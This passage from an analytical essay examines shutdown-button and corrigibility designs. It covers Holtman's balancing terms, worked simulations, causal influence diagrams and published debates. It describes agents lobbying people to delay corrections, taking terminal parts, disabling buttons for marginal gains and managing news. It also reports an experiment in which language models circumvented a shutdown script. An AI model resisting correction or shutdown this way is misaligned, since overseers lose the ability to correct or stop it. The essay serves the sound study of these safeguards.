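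The 2020 design avoids virtual self-sabotage in a similar way. The container reward function is outside the world, where no device can read it. The real agent and the imagined agents in the balancing term also start from the same state, with the same payload in the core, so a detector cannot distinguish them.

### People who give up on the terminal

The isolation condition does not prevent lobbying in general. Suppose the workers' display is wired to the input terminal instead of the core. Holtman points out that a sensor inside the terminal does not violate S2, even if its readings always match the payload in the core, because the physical terminal is part of the rest of the world, x. With this wiring, the isolation condition and S2 both hold. But the workers still slow down after the upload, and postponing it still brings the agent a gain of 5.3 against a loss of 1.2. The agent therefore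 still lobbies, and S2 holds because it would lobby in the same way even if someone cut the cable between the terminal and the core.

Holtman's second toy world, from the same 2020 paper, has a more dramatic version of this problem. As before, people upload the electric payload at the end of step 6 unless the agent lobbies. But now, if the factory goes on building petrol cars and further uploads have no effect, they conclude that something is broken. After three steps of unwanted petrol cars, they attack the factory and permanently disable its petrol-car equipment, leaving the electric-car equipment intact. The agent can lobby to postpone the attack as well as the upload.

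The attack happens only in the virtual future, the part of the balancing term that values the old goal as if it had stayed in force. In that future the agent ignores the upload, and the people respond with the attack. In reality the attack never happens, because the agent switches to electric cars as soon as the new payload arrives.

With no lobbying power, the virtual future after the upload consists of 3 steps of petrol cars and 16 steps of electric cars, which are worth 1 each under the old payload. Its value is 54.2 + 59.4 = 113.6, compared with 173.0 if nobody attacked. The balancing term falls from 86.5 to 27.1, so the agent is no longer compensated for a full lifetime of petrol cars. If it could delay the upload by one step, the imagined attack would also come one step later, which would add 10 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 3.9 to the agent's total.

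In Holtman's simulations, the agent lobbies before the upload at lobbying powers from 0.4 to 0.8, but not at 0.3 or below, or at 1.0 or above. The published runs fit a rule in which the imagined attack comes after step 9 and each lobbying action, before or after the upload, delays it by the lobbying power, with the total delay rounded up to a whole step. Because of discounting, the agent loses less utility by lobbying later, so it lobbies before the upload only if the imagined agent could not gain enough time by lobbying afterwards.

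- At a power of 0.3, four lobbying actions after the upload put off the attack until the end of step 11. Putting it off for one more step would take three more actions, two of them before the upload. They would cost 3.19 and gain 3.14, so the agent leaves the real upload alone.
- At 0.4, three actions after the upload achieve the same delay. Five more put off the attack until the end of step 13, which costs 4.9 and gains 6.0. Four of the eight actions fall before the upload, and people end up making the upload two steps late.
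- At 0.8, an imagined agent that lobbied in every step from step 7 onward could hold off the attack only until the end of step 21. If it starts in step 6, it can hold off the attack for the rest of the factory's life, so the real agent starts lobbying in step 6.
- At 1.0, each action gains a full step, in which the agent can lobby again. The imagined agent can wait until step 9 to begin, and the real agent has no reason to lobby before the upload.

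The incentive disappears as the agent becomes more powerful because the imagined agent can then ignore the people's correction and hold them off indefinitely. Holtman finds this disappearance encouraging, but it depends on the people being as easy to lobby after the machine has ignored them as they were before. If they stopped listening to it then, only lobbying before the upload would help. At a power of 1, the agent would gain 3.9 from its first lobbying action in step 6 and give up 1.2 to take it, and it would keep lobbying for as long as the gain exceeded the loss. Greater power would make the problem worse.

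None of this contradicts the theorems. The model includes the attack, and the agent predicts it correctly. But the people's decision to attack belongs to P^X, the part of the world that S2 holds fixed when it compares different sources of the signal. S1 even requires the lobbying, because an agent permanently devoted to petrol cars would lobby in this world.

Holtman doubts that any design can fully suppress this remaining incentive in all real cases, and considers the limitation acceptable. Penalising manipulation directly would require a sensor that detects it without loopholes, which nobody can build, whereas the safety layer needs only signals that are easy to provide. This is a reasonable defence of the layer as one safeguard among several. Hudson's later work keeps a similar restriction, defining corrigible goals as those that allow changes requested through "designated channels", which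 do not include an attack on the factory.

### Assumptions as missing arrows

A *causal influence diagram* makes assumptions of this kind visible. Each node stands for a decision, a reward or some other variable, and each arrow means that one variable may directly influence another. If there is no arrow between two nodes, the designer assumes that neither directly influences the other. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses these diagrams to compare safety proposals by their objectives and causal assumptions.

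Holtman's diagram of the 2020 agent has a node IP_t for the signals at step t and a node X_t for the rest of the world. It represents the isolation condition by having no arrow from IP_t to X_{t+1}. The diagram does not show what the safety layer achieves. Holtman notes that it fits the agent without a balancing term equally well. That agent lobbies at every power above zero in the first toy world.

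Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give a rule for reading incentives from a diagram with a single decision. Earlier work had counted anything that an agent would benefit from changing. By that standard, a chess program has an incentive concerning its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it can't bring one about. Carey and colleagues instead ask what the agent gains by influencing a variable X through its own decision D. There is a *control incentive* on X if, under every optimal policy, the agent can find itself in a situation where some alternative decision d gives

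E[U_{X_d} | what the agent knows] ≠ E[U | what the agent knows].

U is the agent's total reward. U_{X_d} is the reward it would get if it kept its actual decision but X took the value it would have had under d.

Their example is a system that selects social media posts and gets a reward for each click. Suppose it chooses two posts, each about cats or pandas, for a user who clicks on 60% of cat posts and 50% of panda posts. Seeing one panda post makes the user like pandas more and click on 90% of later panda posts, while cat posts change nothing. Two panda posts get 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 clicks on average and two cat posts get 1.2, so the system shows pandas. If the user's opinion had stayed as it would be after cat posts, the two panda posts would have gotten only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. This differs from 1.4, so the system has a control incentive on the user's opinion.

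Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if it contains a path of arrows from the decision through X to a reward. Without such a path, no choice of probabilities and rewards creates the incentive, but a path guarantees only that at least one choice does. They prove the latter with a model in which every variable along the path copies the one before it, so that the reward equals the decision. Omitting an arrow is therefore a stronger assumption than including one, since including it can only remove a guarantee that there is no incentive.

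To remove the incentive, they propose rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks, based on a model of the user's original opinions. Two panda posts then score 1.0 and two cat posts 1.2, so the system shows the cat posts. No arrow leads from the user's changed opinion to the reward, so the system no longer gains by changing opinions. A comment in *counterfactual control incentives*, an Alignment Forum discussion, stresses that the arrow from the posts to the user's opinion remains. The system may therefore still change opinions as a side effect.

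The result fails if an added arrow lets changed opinions influence the reward through the click prediction. This can happen, for example, if the engineers train the predictor on users who have already seen long series of posts. The predictor learns that a second panda post does better than the first, and predicts 1.4 clicks for two panda posts. The system then goes back to showing pandas. Carey and colleagues warn that the prediction must not include the effect of changed opinions. They suggest a predictor that treats posts as independent of one another, or one trained by showing each user a single post.

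The same change to the car factory brings back the lobbying. By S1, the agent plans as if its rewards will always come from the current payload. To apply the theorem, we treat the agent's next action as the single decision and assume that later actions follow fixed rules that depend only on X. Before the change, the action influences the world, and the world influences later signals and rewards, but no arrow leads from those signals to anything that affects a reward. The agent therefore has no control incentive on the signals. The display wired to the core adds an arrow from IP_t to X_{t+1}, which completes a path from the action through the world to the signal, and then through the workers' speed to the reward. In the earlier example, that path was worth 5.3 to the agent.

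The diagram of the second toy world needs no added arrow. It correctly shows no control incentive on the signal, but it cannot show the incentive to influence the people, because it combines the people, their decision to attack and the machinery in one node, X. A more detailed diagram would show a path from the agent's action through the people's decision and the machinery to the reward. Carey and Everitt use separate nodes for the human's request, the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself, so their model can represent a person who pulls the plug directly, whatever the agent decides. They accept that indifference methods remove the incentive to control the human's instruction, but this result covers only the instruction. Carey and colleagues similarly warn about proxies, noting that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if an incentive on a related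 variable leads to the same decisions.

Observing the agent at work may not reveal whether an arrow is missing. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that imply the same probabilities under every policy, although only one diagram in each pair shows the incentives correctly. The factory display has the same problem. As long as the terminal works, the payload in the core always matches the last upload, so a record of the workers slowing down after each upload fits either wiring. To find out which wiring they have, engineers would have to change the payload in the core without touching the terminal and see whether the workers slowed down.

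## A button whose meaning is known

Each of the three cases in Holtman's 2019 reward function has a *predicate*, a test such as "button just pressed" that is true or false in a given world state. All three equalities in the theorem depend on these predicates.

The proofs require only that exactly one of the three button conditions is true in every state, that "just pressed" comes between the other two and lasts one step, and that "pressed earlier" then stays true forever. The algebra doesn't depend on people or buttons, so if the designer replaced the press with the first rainfall after switch-on, the same proof would show that the agent pursues R′_N until it rains and R_S from then on. The theorem is about human control only if "button just pressed" is true exactly when authorised people have pressed the button, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

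Holtman assumes that the agent knows whether the button has been pressed. The predicates are sensor functions, like the ones that count new cars, and they represent the compute core's ability to read an attached sensing system. Holtman notes that such a system can fail, and that an object built to look like a car could fool it, but leaves this kind of deception out of scope and assumes that the sensor functions "do what they say they do". They also always return a single value, so the agent is never only 90% sure that somebody has pressed the button.

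### From a decision to a stored value

In a real factory, four things have to happen before the agent changes its goal:

- Authorised people decide to intervene.
- Somebody physically presses the button or enters an upload.
- An electrical signal travels to the compute core.
- The agent's program reads a value from that signal.

The 2019 model merges all four. A predicate reads the state x directly, and x includes the people's minds, the button and the cable. The 2020 model separates the value in the core, i, from everything that leads up to it. Holtman connects the two with a definition under which i equals the last uploaded reward function as long as the terminal is not broken or damaged.

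The proofs of S1 and S2 never use that part of the definition. Neither the signal condition nor the isolation condition depends on where i came from. If somebody cut the cable and i kept its old value forever, both theorems would still hold, but the agent would keep building petrol cars even as people typed new instructions into the disconnected terminal.

Holtman warns that the agent may want the physical terminal's components as spare parts, because S2 covers only the digital copy of the signal. Suppose a fault has halved petrol production, a circuit board from the terminal would repair it, and fetching the board takes one step. With 20 steps left, the agent loses 10 in that step and gains 77.8 over the other 19. An agent permanently devoted to petrol cars would take the board, so by S1 the real agent takes it too. The people's next upload then never arrives. The agent would have taken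 the board even if nobody had planned an upload, so it did not act to stop one. Soares and colleagues had already raised this risk in 2015, and Holtman accepts that any real implementation would need measures against it.

Holtman suggests that a more convenient terminal could accept spoken instructions such as "Never again take a shortcut by driving over the cat". This would add a step between people and the core, because a program would have to translate the instructions into a reward function. S1 would apply to the translation, even if it didn't match what the speaker meant.

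### Coerced, forged and lost presses

These are some of the ways in which the people's decision and the value in the core can come apart:

| Event | Did authorised people freely decide to intervene? | Value in the core | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robber forces an operator to press | No | Pressed | The agent changes its goal |
| An intruder presses | No | Pressed | The agent changes its goal |
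| Somebody feeds a forged signal into the cable | No | Pressed | The agent changes its goal |
| A broken wire blocks a real press | Yes | Not pressed | The agent keeps its old goal |

If the predicates follow the value in the core, none of these cases contradicts the theorems. Holtman's description of the terminal mentions authorised persons, but the model has no variable for authority, so passwords, locks and guards have to keep everyone else out. The balancing term gives the agent no reason to support these safeguards, because it compensates the agent for an intruder's upload exactly as it does for a legitimate one. The agent would protect the terminal from an intruder only if its current payload made that worthwhile.

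Who should be allowed to press the button is also unsettled. The 2015 abstract calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what "its creators regard as a corrective intervention", which makes the creators the judges of what counts as a correction. Holtman treats this as an open policy question. The owners of an agent may profit from behaviour that the rest of society wants to stop, and emergency services may need to press the button without asking the owners first. Such conflicts of interest are not new, as Holtman observes, but until somebody settles them, "a press by the wrong person" has no definite meaning.

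Engineering can change which failures are likely. In one design from the 2019 paper, a remote operations centre keeps sending the core a message that permits it to go on using R_N. The centre signs each message with a private key that the agent doesn't have. If the messages stop, the core responds as if the button had been pressed. A broken wire therefore stops the agent instead of leaving it running, and anyone who wants to keep it running against the operators' will has to crack the encryption or steal the key. However, anyone who can cut the cable can trigger a shutdown. Holtman considers a silently disabled button more dangerous than an unwanted press, so the design makes sense wherever stopping is safe. It doesn't protect against coercion, since a robber who controls the centre's staff can make them send correctly signed messages.

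An intermittent fault causes a different problem, because it breaks the order of the three predicates. Suppose people press the button after step 6 in the car factory, but a loose contact makes the core read "just pressed" for one step and "not pressed" afterwards. In that step the agent earns 10 from electric cars and collects the balancing term of 86.5, which is meant to compensate it for 19 steps without petrol cars. It then returns to building petrol cars for 18 steps, which are worth 153.0 at the time of the press. The total is 249.5 instead of 173.0, so an agent that foresaw this would gain 76.5 by loosening the contact. If the core instead skipped "just pressed" and went straight to "pressed earlier", the agent would never receive the balancing term and would again have a reason to delay the press.

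The 2020 design withstands the loose contact. When the old payload returns, the agent receives a second balancing term equal to the value of 18 steps of electric cars minus the value of 18 steps of petrol cars, or 85.0 − 170.0 = −85.0. Discounted by one step, this term is −76.5, which brings the total back to 173.0.

### What shutting down requires

Even a signal that always matches the people's decision helps little unless the agent has a suitable goal to switch to. The abstract MIRI posted in 2014 describes an agent that shuts down "safely", but the formal work took that goal, U_S, as given.

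Holtman's 2019 paper sketches a definition under which an agent has stopped when certain physical quantities, such as motion and the rate of some kinds of energy conversion, are as low as possible in the parts of the world it owns. Holtman includes ownership because of cases like a hobby club that the agent has founded and subsidised, where people meet to build petrol engines for its cars. After a button press, the agent would presumably end the subsidy. It is less clear whether it may disband the club, or whether it must stop the members from starting another one with their own money. Property rights offer a possible boundary, but somebody would have to write it into R_S before switching the agent on.

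The paper's conclusion proposes a way around this. R_S could simply make the agent accept an authorised update quickly, and the update could describe whatever stopping behaviour people want. The input terminal of 2020 works this way. It removes most of defect 4 of the 2015 construction, the need for a finished specification of safe shutdown. People can wait until they know which machines are running and what has gone wrong, then name the activities they want to end and specify the steps in order. Holtman expects this to be easier than describing a safe shutdown for every situation in advance, which seems right.

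People must now write the specification, possibly in the middle of an emergency. Suppose a crane is holding up an engine, and people hastily upload a function that subtracts 1 for every step in which the crane moves. Halting the crane at once loses nothing, while lowering the engine takes four steps and loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 ≈ 3.4, so the agent leaves the engine hanging. People can then upload a better function that also subtracts 1 for every step in which the engine hangs. Leaving the engine hanging forever now loses 10 and lowering it loses about 6.9, so the agent lowers it. The second upload helps only if it arrives before the engine falls on someone.

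People also need labels that the agent's model contains. In Holtman's learning agent, a payload is code that looks up quantities in the estimate X by their labels, such as the label for petrol cars built. To stop a machine that the agent designed last week, the code would need a label for something that machine does. If X has no entry under that label, the agent uses a default distribution or interpolates from other data, so it would be carrying out the order based on a guess.

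Some emergencies leave no time for an upload. Holtman gives the core and the safety-critical sensors and actuators enough backup power to complete a shutdown process after the main supply fails. The payload has to define that process in advance, and Holtman concedes that keeping the definition up to date may be hard once the agent starts redesigning its factory's equipment. Handling a power failure therefore still requires the specification that, according to defect 4, nobody has.

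*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) is more optimistic about shutdown as a goal. It proposes building AI systems that want to be shut down, partly because shutdown is easier to define than the plausible alternatives. Such a system would press its own off-button if it had access to it. The claim that shutdown is easier to define is convincing for a program on a single computer, where being off is a simple physical condition. But an agent that presses its off-button while the engine is in the air achieves the same goal just as completely, so defining "off" is not enough to define "safely off".

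### The dispute over what the proofs cover

In 2021 Holtman published an online overview of the many meanings people had given the word "corrigibility", and mentioned his 2019 paper as an advance on the 2015 results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, replied in the comments. He had not yet read the 2019 paper, but he called the claims in its abstract very large and advised readers to look carefully before accepting them.

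Alex Turner, a researcher known for work on power-seeking in AI, agreed. Turner suspected that the result covered only a known environment and an agent with a known *ontology*, the set of categories into which its model divides the world. In that case, a designer can point to the event "shutdown button pressed" in the agent's model and make the agent indifferent to it. Turner argued that nobody knows how to pick out such events reliably in general. An agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 can't tell from that signal whether a person has pressed the button or a rock has fallen on it. Turner also wanted more from corrigibility than indifference. A corrigible agent would somehow be aware that its own motives might be flawed beyond repair, and would defer to people for that reason. Turner saw no way even to begin formalising this.

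Holtman replied that the paper makes no such claim. Its abstract limits the result to non-hostile universes, and much of its text explores the conditions. Five of its six desiderata come directly from the 2015 paper, and Holtman added the sixth, which concerns keeping the equipment needed for shutdown. Turner had suggested that "corrigible" in the paper means having a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behaviour in certain situations. Holtman called this broadly correct and asked why anyone would expect more from a mathematical paper.

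Holtman intended any press of the button, even by a rock, to stop the agent. He did not trust a learned classifier to distinguish people from rocks in every future emergency, and preferred to accept an occasional accidental stop. Engineers routinely connect simple binary signals to AI systems, and can test those systems under the conditions in which they will work and then keep the conditions from changing. Turner doubted that people would survive such tests of a very capable system, and asked whether keeping conditions constant meant pausing the world forever. Holtman answered with the example of a paperclip factory, where barriers, human oversight and automatic interlocks contain the agent and keep out unfamiliar people and technologies. He advised against building an agent that rebuilds its whole reasoning system and may end up with new categories.

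Turner's description only partly fits the 2019 design. The designer doesn't need to know the environment, since the theorem holds for every world that satisfies its conditions, but the agent has to know it perfectly. The designer does need the ontology, because somebody has to write the predicate "button just pressed" in terms of the world state. The learning agent of 2020 doesn't have to recognise a press in its model of the world, because its core receives i directly. But the payload still has to refer to cars, cranes and people, which again requires an ontology.

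Holtman is right that the paper states its conditions, but wrong to claim in the reply that it proves all six desiderata. The paper's three equalities cover only two of them, so Yudkowsky's caution on that point was justified.

### Requests in place of a button

Thorstad changes the problem so that it no longer depends on a button. In this version, an agent in certain circumstances C should shut down when asked and should not try to prevent such requests. It should otherwise pursue its goals competently. A request can take any form, including a button press. Because Thorstad's subject is existential risk, C consists of the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

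This requires less of the agent than the 2015 list does. An agent that meets it may refuse a robber who wants to halt a harmless factory. But somebody has to be able to tell when C applies. If the agent decides, then misjudging the consequences of its plan also means misjudging whether it has to stop. To write C into the agent, the designers need a description of the actions that lead to catastrophe, which they could use to forbid those actions directly. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases when all other assurances have failed, and an agent's own judgement of its circumstances is one of those assurances.

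Thorstad answers that a request to shut down gives the agent information. The example is a dog that wants to eat something foul but drops it when told to. Its preference changes once it hears the request. Thornley's theorem, which predicts that agents will often interfere with the button, describes a choice made without any earlier request. Thorstad adds an earlier stage at which a person may ask the agent to shut down. An agent that hears the request should think a catastrophe more likely, and if it cares about respecting people's preferences, it also has a reason to prefer futures in which it complies.

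Whether the agent obeys a shutdown request depends on how reliable it thinks people are, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its plan is catastrophic. Carrying on is worth −100 if the plan is catastrophic and 10 if it isn't, and shutting down is worth 0. The agent expects people to request a shutdown in 95% of catastrophic cases and 5% of harmless ones. A request then raises the chance of catastrophe to 16%, which makes carrying on worth about −7.7, so the agent shuts down. If it instead expects false alarms in 20% of harmless cases, a request raises the chance to only 4.6%. Carrying on is then worth about 5, so the agent ignores the request. It starts ignoring requests when the false-alarm rate it expects rises above about 9.6%.

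As in the off-switch game, the agent defers only if it thinks people are rational enough. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the agent cannot learn how rational people are from behaviour alone, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and mistakes. Designers therefore have to build in an assumption about people's rationality. An indifferent agent needs no such assumption, since it never considers why somebody pressed the button. So it obeys a genuine press that an overconfident agent would dismiss, but it also obeys the robber.

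An experiment that Thorstad discusses suggests that requests can also be unclear. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by a team at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting when the instruction also explained that they should comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. At least some of the apparent resistance therefore arose because the models had not been told clearly how to comply.

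## Incentives to press, block or bet on the button

The 2015 balancing term failed desiderata 2 and 3, which forbid incentives to prevent or cause the press, because it measured the value of normal operation *given that nobody presses the button*. That condition led the agent to manage the news (defect 2) and, in a simulated world, also made the formula impossible to evaluate.

### Conditioning on an impossible event

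The 2015 model has a single action before the press. To apply its formula to the car factory, Holtman had to decide which action plays that part in a longer run, and chose the last one before the press. The first half of the balancing term then averages the value of normal operation over those results of the action in which nobody presses the button. Each result counts in proportion to

p(result and no press) / p(no press).

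An agent that has not lobbied knows in step 6 that people will press the button at the end of the step. Both probabilities are zero, so the fraction is undefined.

Holtman's simulator sets the undefined half of the balancing term to zero. The other half, which assumes a press, is still defined. It counts the 10 petrol cars of step 6 at −2 each, plus the discounted value of the electric cars that follow, which gives −20 + 0.9 × 86.5 ≈ 57.8. The balancing term becomes 0 − 57.8 = −57.8 instead of 86.5, so a press hurts this agent more than it would an uncorrected agent. At a lobbying power of 0.2, the uncorrected agent lobbies for a later press in one step, while this agent does so in several. Holtman notes that no other constant would restore the balance. The value needed for the missing half changes with the number of steps left, from about 173 with 19 left to about 130 with 10 left.

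Holtman then tried the formula without its conditions, so that each half averages over everything that might follow the last action. This version is always defined, but it counts the last step's cars again, under both goals. This produces the unearned bonus of 36 (9 petrol cars × 4) after a lobbying step, and a bonus of 40 after an ordinary step with 10 petrol cars.

Because of discounting, the agent prefers to collect the bonus early. The bonus alone is enough to explain Holtman's runs:

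- With no lobbying, the press comes after step 6 and the bonus is worth 40 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 21.3 at the start.
- At a lobbying power of 0.5, two lobbying actions bring the press forward by one step. The bonus rises to 23.6, but the agent loses 3.1 in petrol cars, so it doesn't lobby.
- At a power of 1, two actions bring the press forward by two steps. The bonus rises to 26.2 and the agent loses 3.4, so it lobbies in steps 2 and 3.
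- At a power of 5, one action in step 1 brings the press to the end of that step. The bonus is then 36 × 0.9 = 32.4, for the loss of a single car.

Holtman's final term, f_c, avoids both faults because it starts from the state just after the press.

### A bet with an arm attached

To test for news management, Holtman gave the simulated agent a bet modelled on the coin and mechanical arm of the 2015 paper. In step 3 only, the agent can build a small arm and gamble. If it wins, it makes 20 petrol cars in that step instead of 10. If it loses, it makes none and the arm presses the button. Building the arm does not reduce production, and Holtman switched off lobbying to keep the results readable.

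| Chance of winning | No correction | 2015 correction | Holtman's f_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Refuses | Bets | Refuses |
| 0.4 | Refuses | Bets | Refuses |
| 0.5 | Refuses | Bets | Indifferent |
| 0.6 | Refuses | Bets | Bets |
| 0.7 | Bets | Bets | Bets |

The uncorrected agent is cautious because a lost bet also brings the press forward by three steps. It would then build electric cars instead of petrol cars in steps 4 to 6, and lose 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ≈ 24.4 on top of the cars it failed to make in step 3. Betting is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above about 69%.

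Under the 2015 correction, losing the bet doesn't leave the agent worse off, because it is then compensated for the 20 cars it would have made by winning, however unlikely winning was. The simulator's treatment of undefined terms would also favour the bet. The agent gets no proper compensation for the scheduled press at the end of step 6, because that press is certain, but it gets full compensation for the press after a lost bet, which is uncertain beforehand. The table therefore doesn't measure news management alone, although it agrees with what Soares and colleagues predicted.

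With f_c, the calculation begins after the bet has been lost. Over the remaining 22 steps, petrol cars would be worth 180.3 and electric cars 90.2. The balancing term adds the difference, bringing the agent's total to 180.3. An agent that wins the bet also expects 180.3 from step 4 onward, so the press makes no difference and only the cars made in step 3 matter. If w is the chance of winning, the bet is worth 40w and ordinary production is worth 20, so the agent breaks even at w = 0.5. If losing also damaged the assembly line, future petrol production would be worth less, and the agent would bear that loss whether or not the button was pressed.

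In the 2015 notation, the old agent maximises E[U_N | no press] and the new one maximises E[U_N]. The new agent gains nothing by linking the press to bad luck or by breaking a link between the press and good luck, so this part of defect 2 no longer occurs.

The press also no longer deters the agent. At a 60% chance of winning, the uncorrected agent turns the bet down and the agent with f_c accepts it, so the button gets pressed early in 40% of cases because of the agent's choice. Holtman counts every such bet, from a 50% chance of winning upwards, as a failure of desideratum 3. The proposed remedy is to make building the arm use up resources and to make the same bet available without it. If the arm used up one petrol car, the bet at 60% would be worth 24 without the arm and 22 with it, so the agent would leave the arm out. The remedy fails when the bet can't be separated from what causes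 the press, as with an experimental process that sometimes catches fire and so leads people to press the button.

### Why dropping the condition is not enough

Soares and colleagues had guessed that counterfactual reasoning might fix news management. They compared their agent to one following evidential decision theory, which ranks each action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Counterfactual reasoning instead imagines that someone intervenes from outside to set the button, leaving everything that happened earlier unchanged. Causal modellers write this intervention as do(no press). Unlike conditioning on no press, it is still defined when a press is certain.

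The 2015 coin, worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails, shows that this change does only half the work. The arm presses the button on tails. Everything depends on what the agent receives after that press:

| How the formula values normal operation after tails | Compensation after tails | Value of building the arm | Value of only watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over cases without a press (2015) | 10 | 10 | 5 |
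| Average under do(no press), starting from the agent's first action | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Value starting from the moment of the press | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the middle row, the intervention leaves the coin fair, but the agent that has seen tails is still compensated for an average toss, so it gains 2.5 by building the arm. The incentive disappears only when the compensation also accounts for what has already happened. f_c does this, and so did Armstrong's 2010 correction, which compared worlds with the same history.

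The alignment researcher John Wentworth's *A shutdown problem proposal* uses interventions in a different design. It divides the agent into two sub-agents, one planning as if the button were held unpressed and the other as if it were held down, and gives each a veto over every action. The proposal acknowledges that the agent acts as though no mechanism could cause the button to be pressed, which is defect 3 again.

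Some drawback of this kind seems unavoidable. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can robustly and coherently combine a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown with a condition called "sane pure bets". This condition restricts how the agent may choose between actions that leave the probability of the event unchanged.

In Holtman's factory, the agent makes a choice that looks insane in this way. In step 6, it can stop production to build a line that makes 20 petrol cars per step. It knows that people will press the button at the end of the step whatever it chooses. It builds the line anyway, gives up ten petrol cars and never uses the line. In effect, it bets a step's production that the press won't happen. In the imagined future that f_c evaluates, the line runs for 19 steps and adds 173.0.

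### When touching the button pays

Even without a reward for a press, the agent might still press or disable the button. Holtman tested this by adding two actions in step 3, one that presses the button and one that permanently disables it. Either action multiplies the number of cars built in that step by a factor.

| Production factor | What the agent with f_c does |
|---|---|
| 0.98 or 0.99 | Leaves the button alone |
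| 1.00 | Is indifferent between pressing, disabling and ordinary work |
| 1.01 or 1.02 | Presses or disables, with no preference between them |

At a factor of 1.01, the agent will disable the only means people have of correcting it in order to make an extra tenth of a car, worth 0.2. This doesn't contradict any theorem, because Holtman proved that before a press the agent acts like one that maximises R′_N, and such an agent would do the same. Desiderata 2 and 3 are unproved, and the equality that formalises desideratum 5 implies that the agent will violate them whenever touching the button helps production.

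Holtman therefore relies on two conditions. The normal goal must not itself give the agent a stake in the button, because f_c doesn't cancel such a stake, and engineers must keep the production factor below 1. Holtman expects the engineering to be fairly easy, because an advanced agent will treat resources as interchangeable and can always use them to make cars instead.

The balancing term makes the engineers' job much easier. Without it, disabling the button in step 3 would let the factory build petrol cars from step 7 to the end. That is worth 56.7 to the agent, so it would give up all of step 3's production, worth 20, to disable the button. With the balancing term, a loss of 1% is enough to deter it. This also answers part of an objection that Soares and colleagues raise against penalties for tampering. They argue that an agent with a motive to resist will search for forms of resistance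 the penalty doesn't cover, and that nobody should build a system that runs such a search. An agent with f_c has no such general motive, so the small loss doesn't have to outweigh a strong incentive.

But a factor for one step does not capture lasting side effects. Suppose the button's safety check slows the line by 1%, and disabling the button would take a full step of production. The agent would lose 20 once and gain 0.2 in every later step. If the factory runs forever, the gains total 1.8 at a discount factor of 0.9 and almost 200 at 0.999, so only an agent with the higher discount factor would disable the button. Engineers therefore have to compare the loss from tampering with everything the agent could gain over its whole planning horizon, including gains they have not anticipated.

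Circumstances can also give an agent pursuing its normal goal an unintended incentive to influence the button. For example, a competitor might offer the factory free parts for as long as the button is out of order. Holtman acknowledges that a clever attacker could create such conditions but leaves specific attacks out of scope. People's reactions can have a similar effect, as in the second toy world, where the agent lobbied to postpone an attack on the factory.

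Holtman uses a button that depends on signed messages as an example of how to make disabling harder. To disable it, the agent would have to set up a false centre that sends valid messages, and physical, digital and institutional security can make it very difficult to steal the private key needed to sign them. The program that checks the messages is inside the core, and Holtman relies on the agent's incentive to protect its own reward function to keep the core intact. R_N could include a penalty for anything that enters a zone around the core and the receiver, though the agent might find loopholes in the definition of the zone.

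All of this supports desideratum 2 more than desideratum 3. Stopping the messages counts as a press, which makes the button hard to disable but also easy to press. If the shortest route for a new drain runs through the cable that carries the messages, the agent has no reason to avoid cutting it, because f_c fully compensates the agent for the resulting shutdown.

### The argument over the "clever idea"

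News management returned to public debate in 2025, when the MIRI retrospective on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies described the switching problem through a dialogue with a computer scientist. After several failed suggestions, the scientist offers "some other clever idea", and is told that it amounts to making the AI believe nobody can ever press the button. Such an AI would terrify the user into pressing the button after each setback. Because its damaged beliefs rule out a press, they also rule out any setback that always leads to one. A footnote limits the claim to some of the proposals MIRI had seen.

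Raemon (2025) reposted this and two related texts on the forum LessWrong as *Why corrigibility is hard, and important*. One commenter reported thinking of a solution within minutes, then learning that it matched Armstrong's utility indifference plus "a known tweak" against news management. The commenter believed it fully solved the narrow problem of switching between two goals at any moment, and wondered why the book treats that problem as open.

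In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When somebody presses it, the device calculates how far Bob is from each place and adjusts his reward to keep his expected total the same. If the bridge is 20 minutes away and the cathedral 30, he gets an extra £10.

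To test MIRI's objection on Bob, suppose midnight is two hours away and the bridge is 20 minutes away, so he expects £100. A road closure then puts the bridge 60 minutes away, and he expects £60. If he frightens Alice into pressing the button when the cathedral is 30 minutes away, he will earn £90 there, but the device will deduct £30, leaving him with the same £60. Under the 2015 rule, if he had arranged for every road closure to lead to a press, the roads would be open in every case without a press, and he would collect £100.

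The commenter is right about this. MIRI's reply conflates an agent that *believes* a press is impossible with one that *plans* as if the button did nothing. The first draws false conclusions about whatever tends to accompany a press, including its own setbacks, while the second can still recognize a setback such as a closed road. Holtman had published a correction of the second type, with a proof, in 2019.

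Nobody in the thread had replied directly to the comment by August 2026. Another reader asked what Yudkowsky or Soares thought of Wentworth's proposal, which seemed to avoid the same objection by using interventions. Much of the other discussion was about whether capable AI systems will maximise expected utility at all. Somebody asked for a different kind of agent whose goals a button could switch safely, and one answer was Thornley's proposal for agents with incomplete preferences. These agents have no preference between being shut down sooner and later. That proposal also needs engineering support, because people must ensure that causing or preventing a shutdown always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

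The claims about Bob need the same support. The commenter says that Bob never has an incentive to manipulate the button, and that he won't spend even a second on a route that would bring him near both destinations. Both claims follow from his caring only about reaching the bridge quickly. If Alice is standing in a narrow passage that would save him a minute, he will push past her, whether or not that sets off the button or breaks it.

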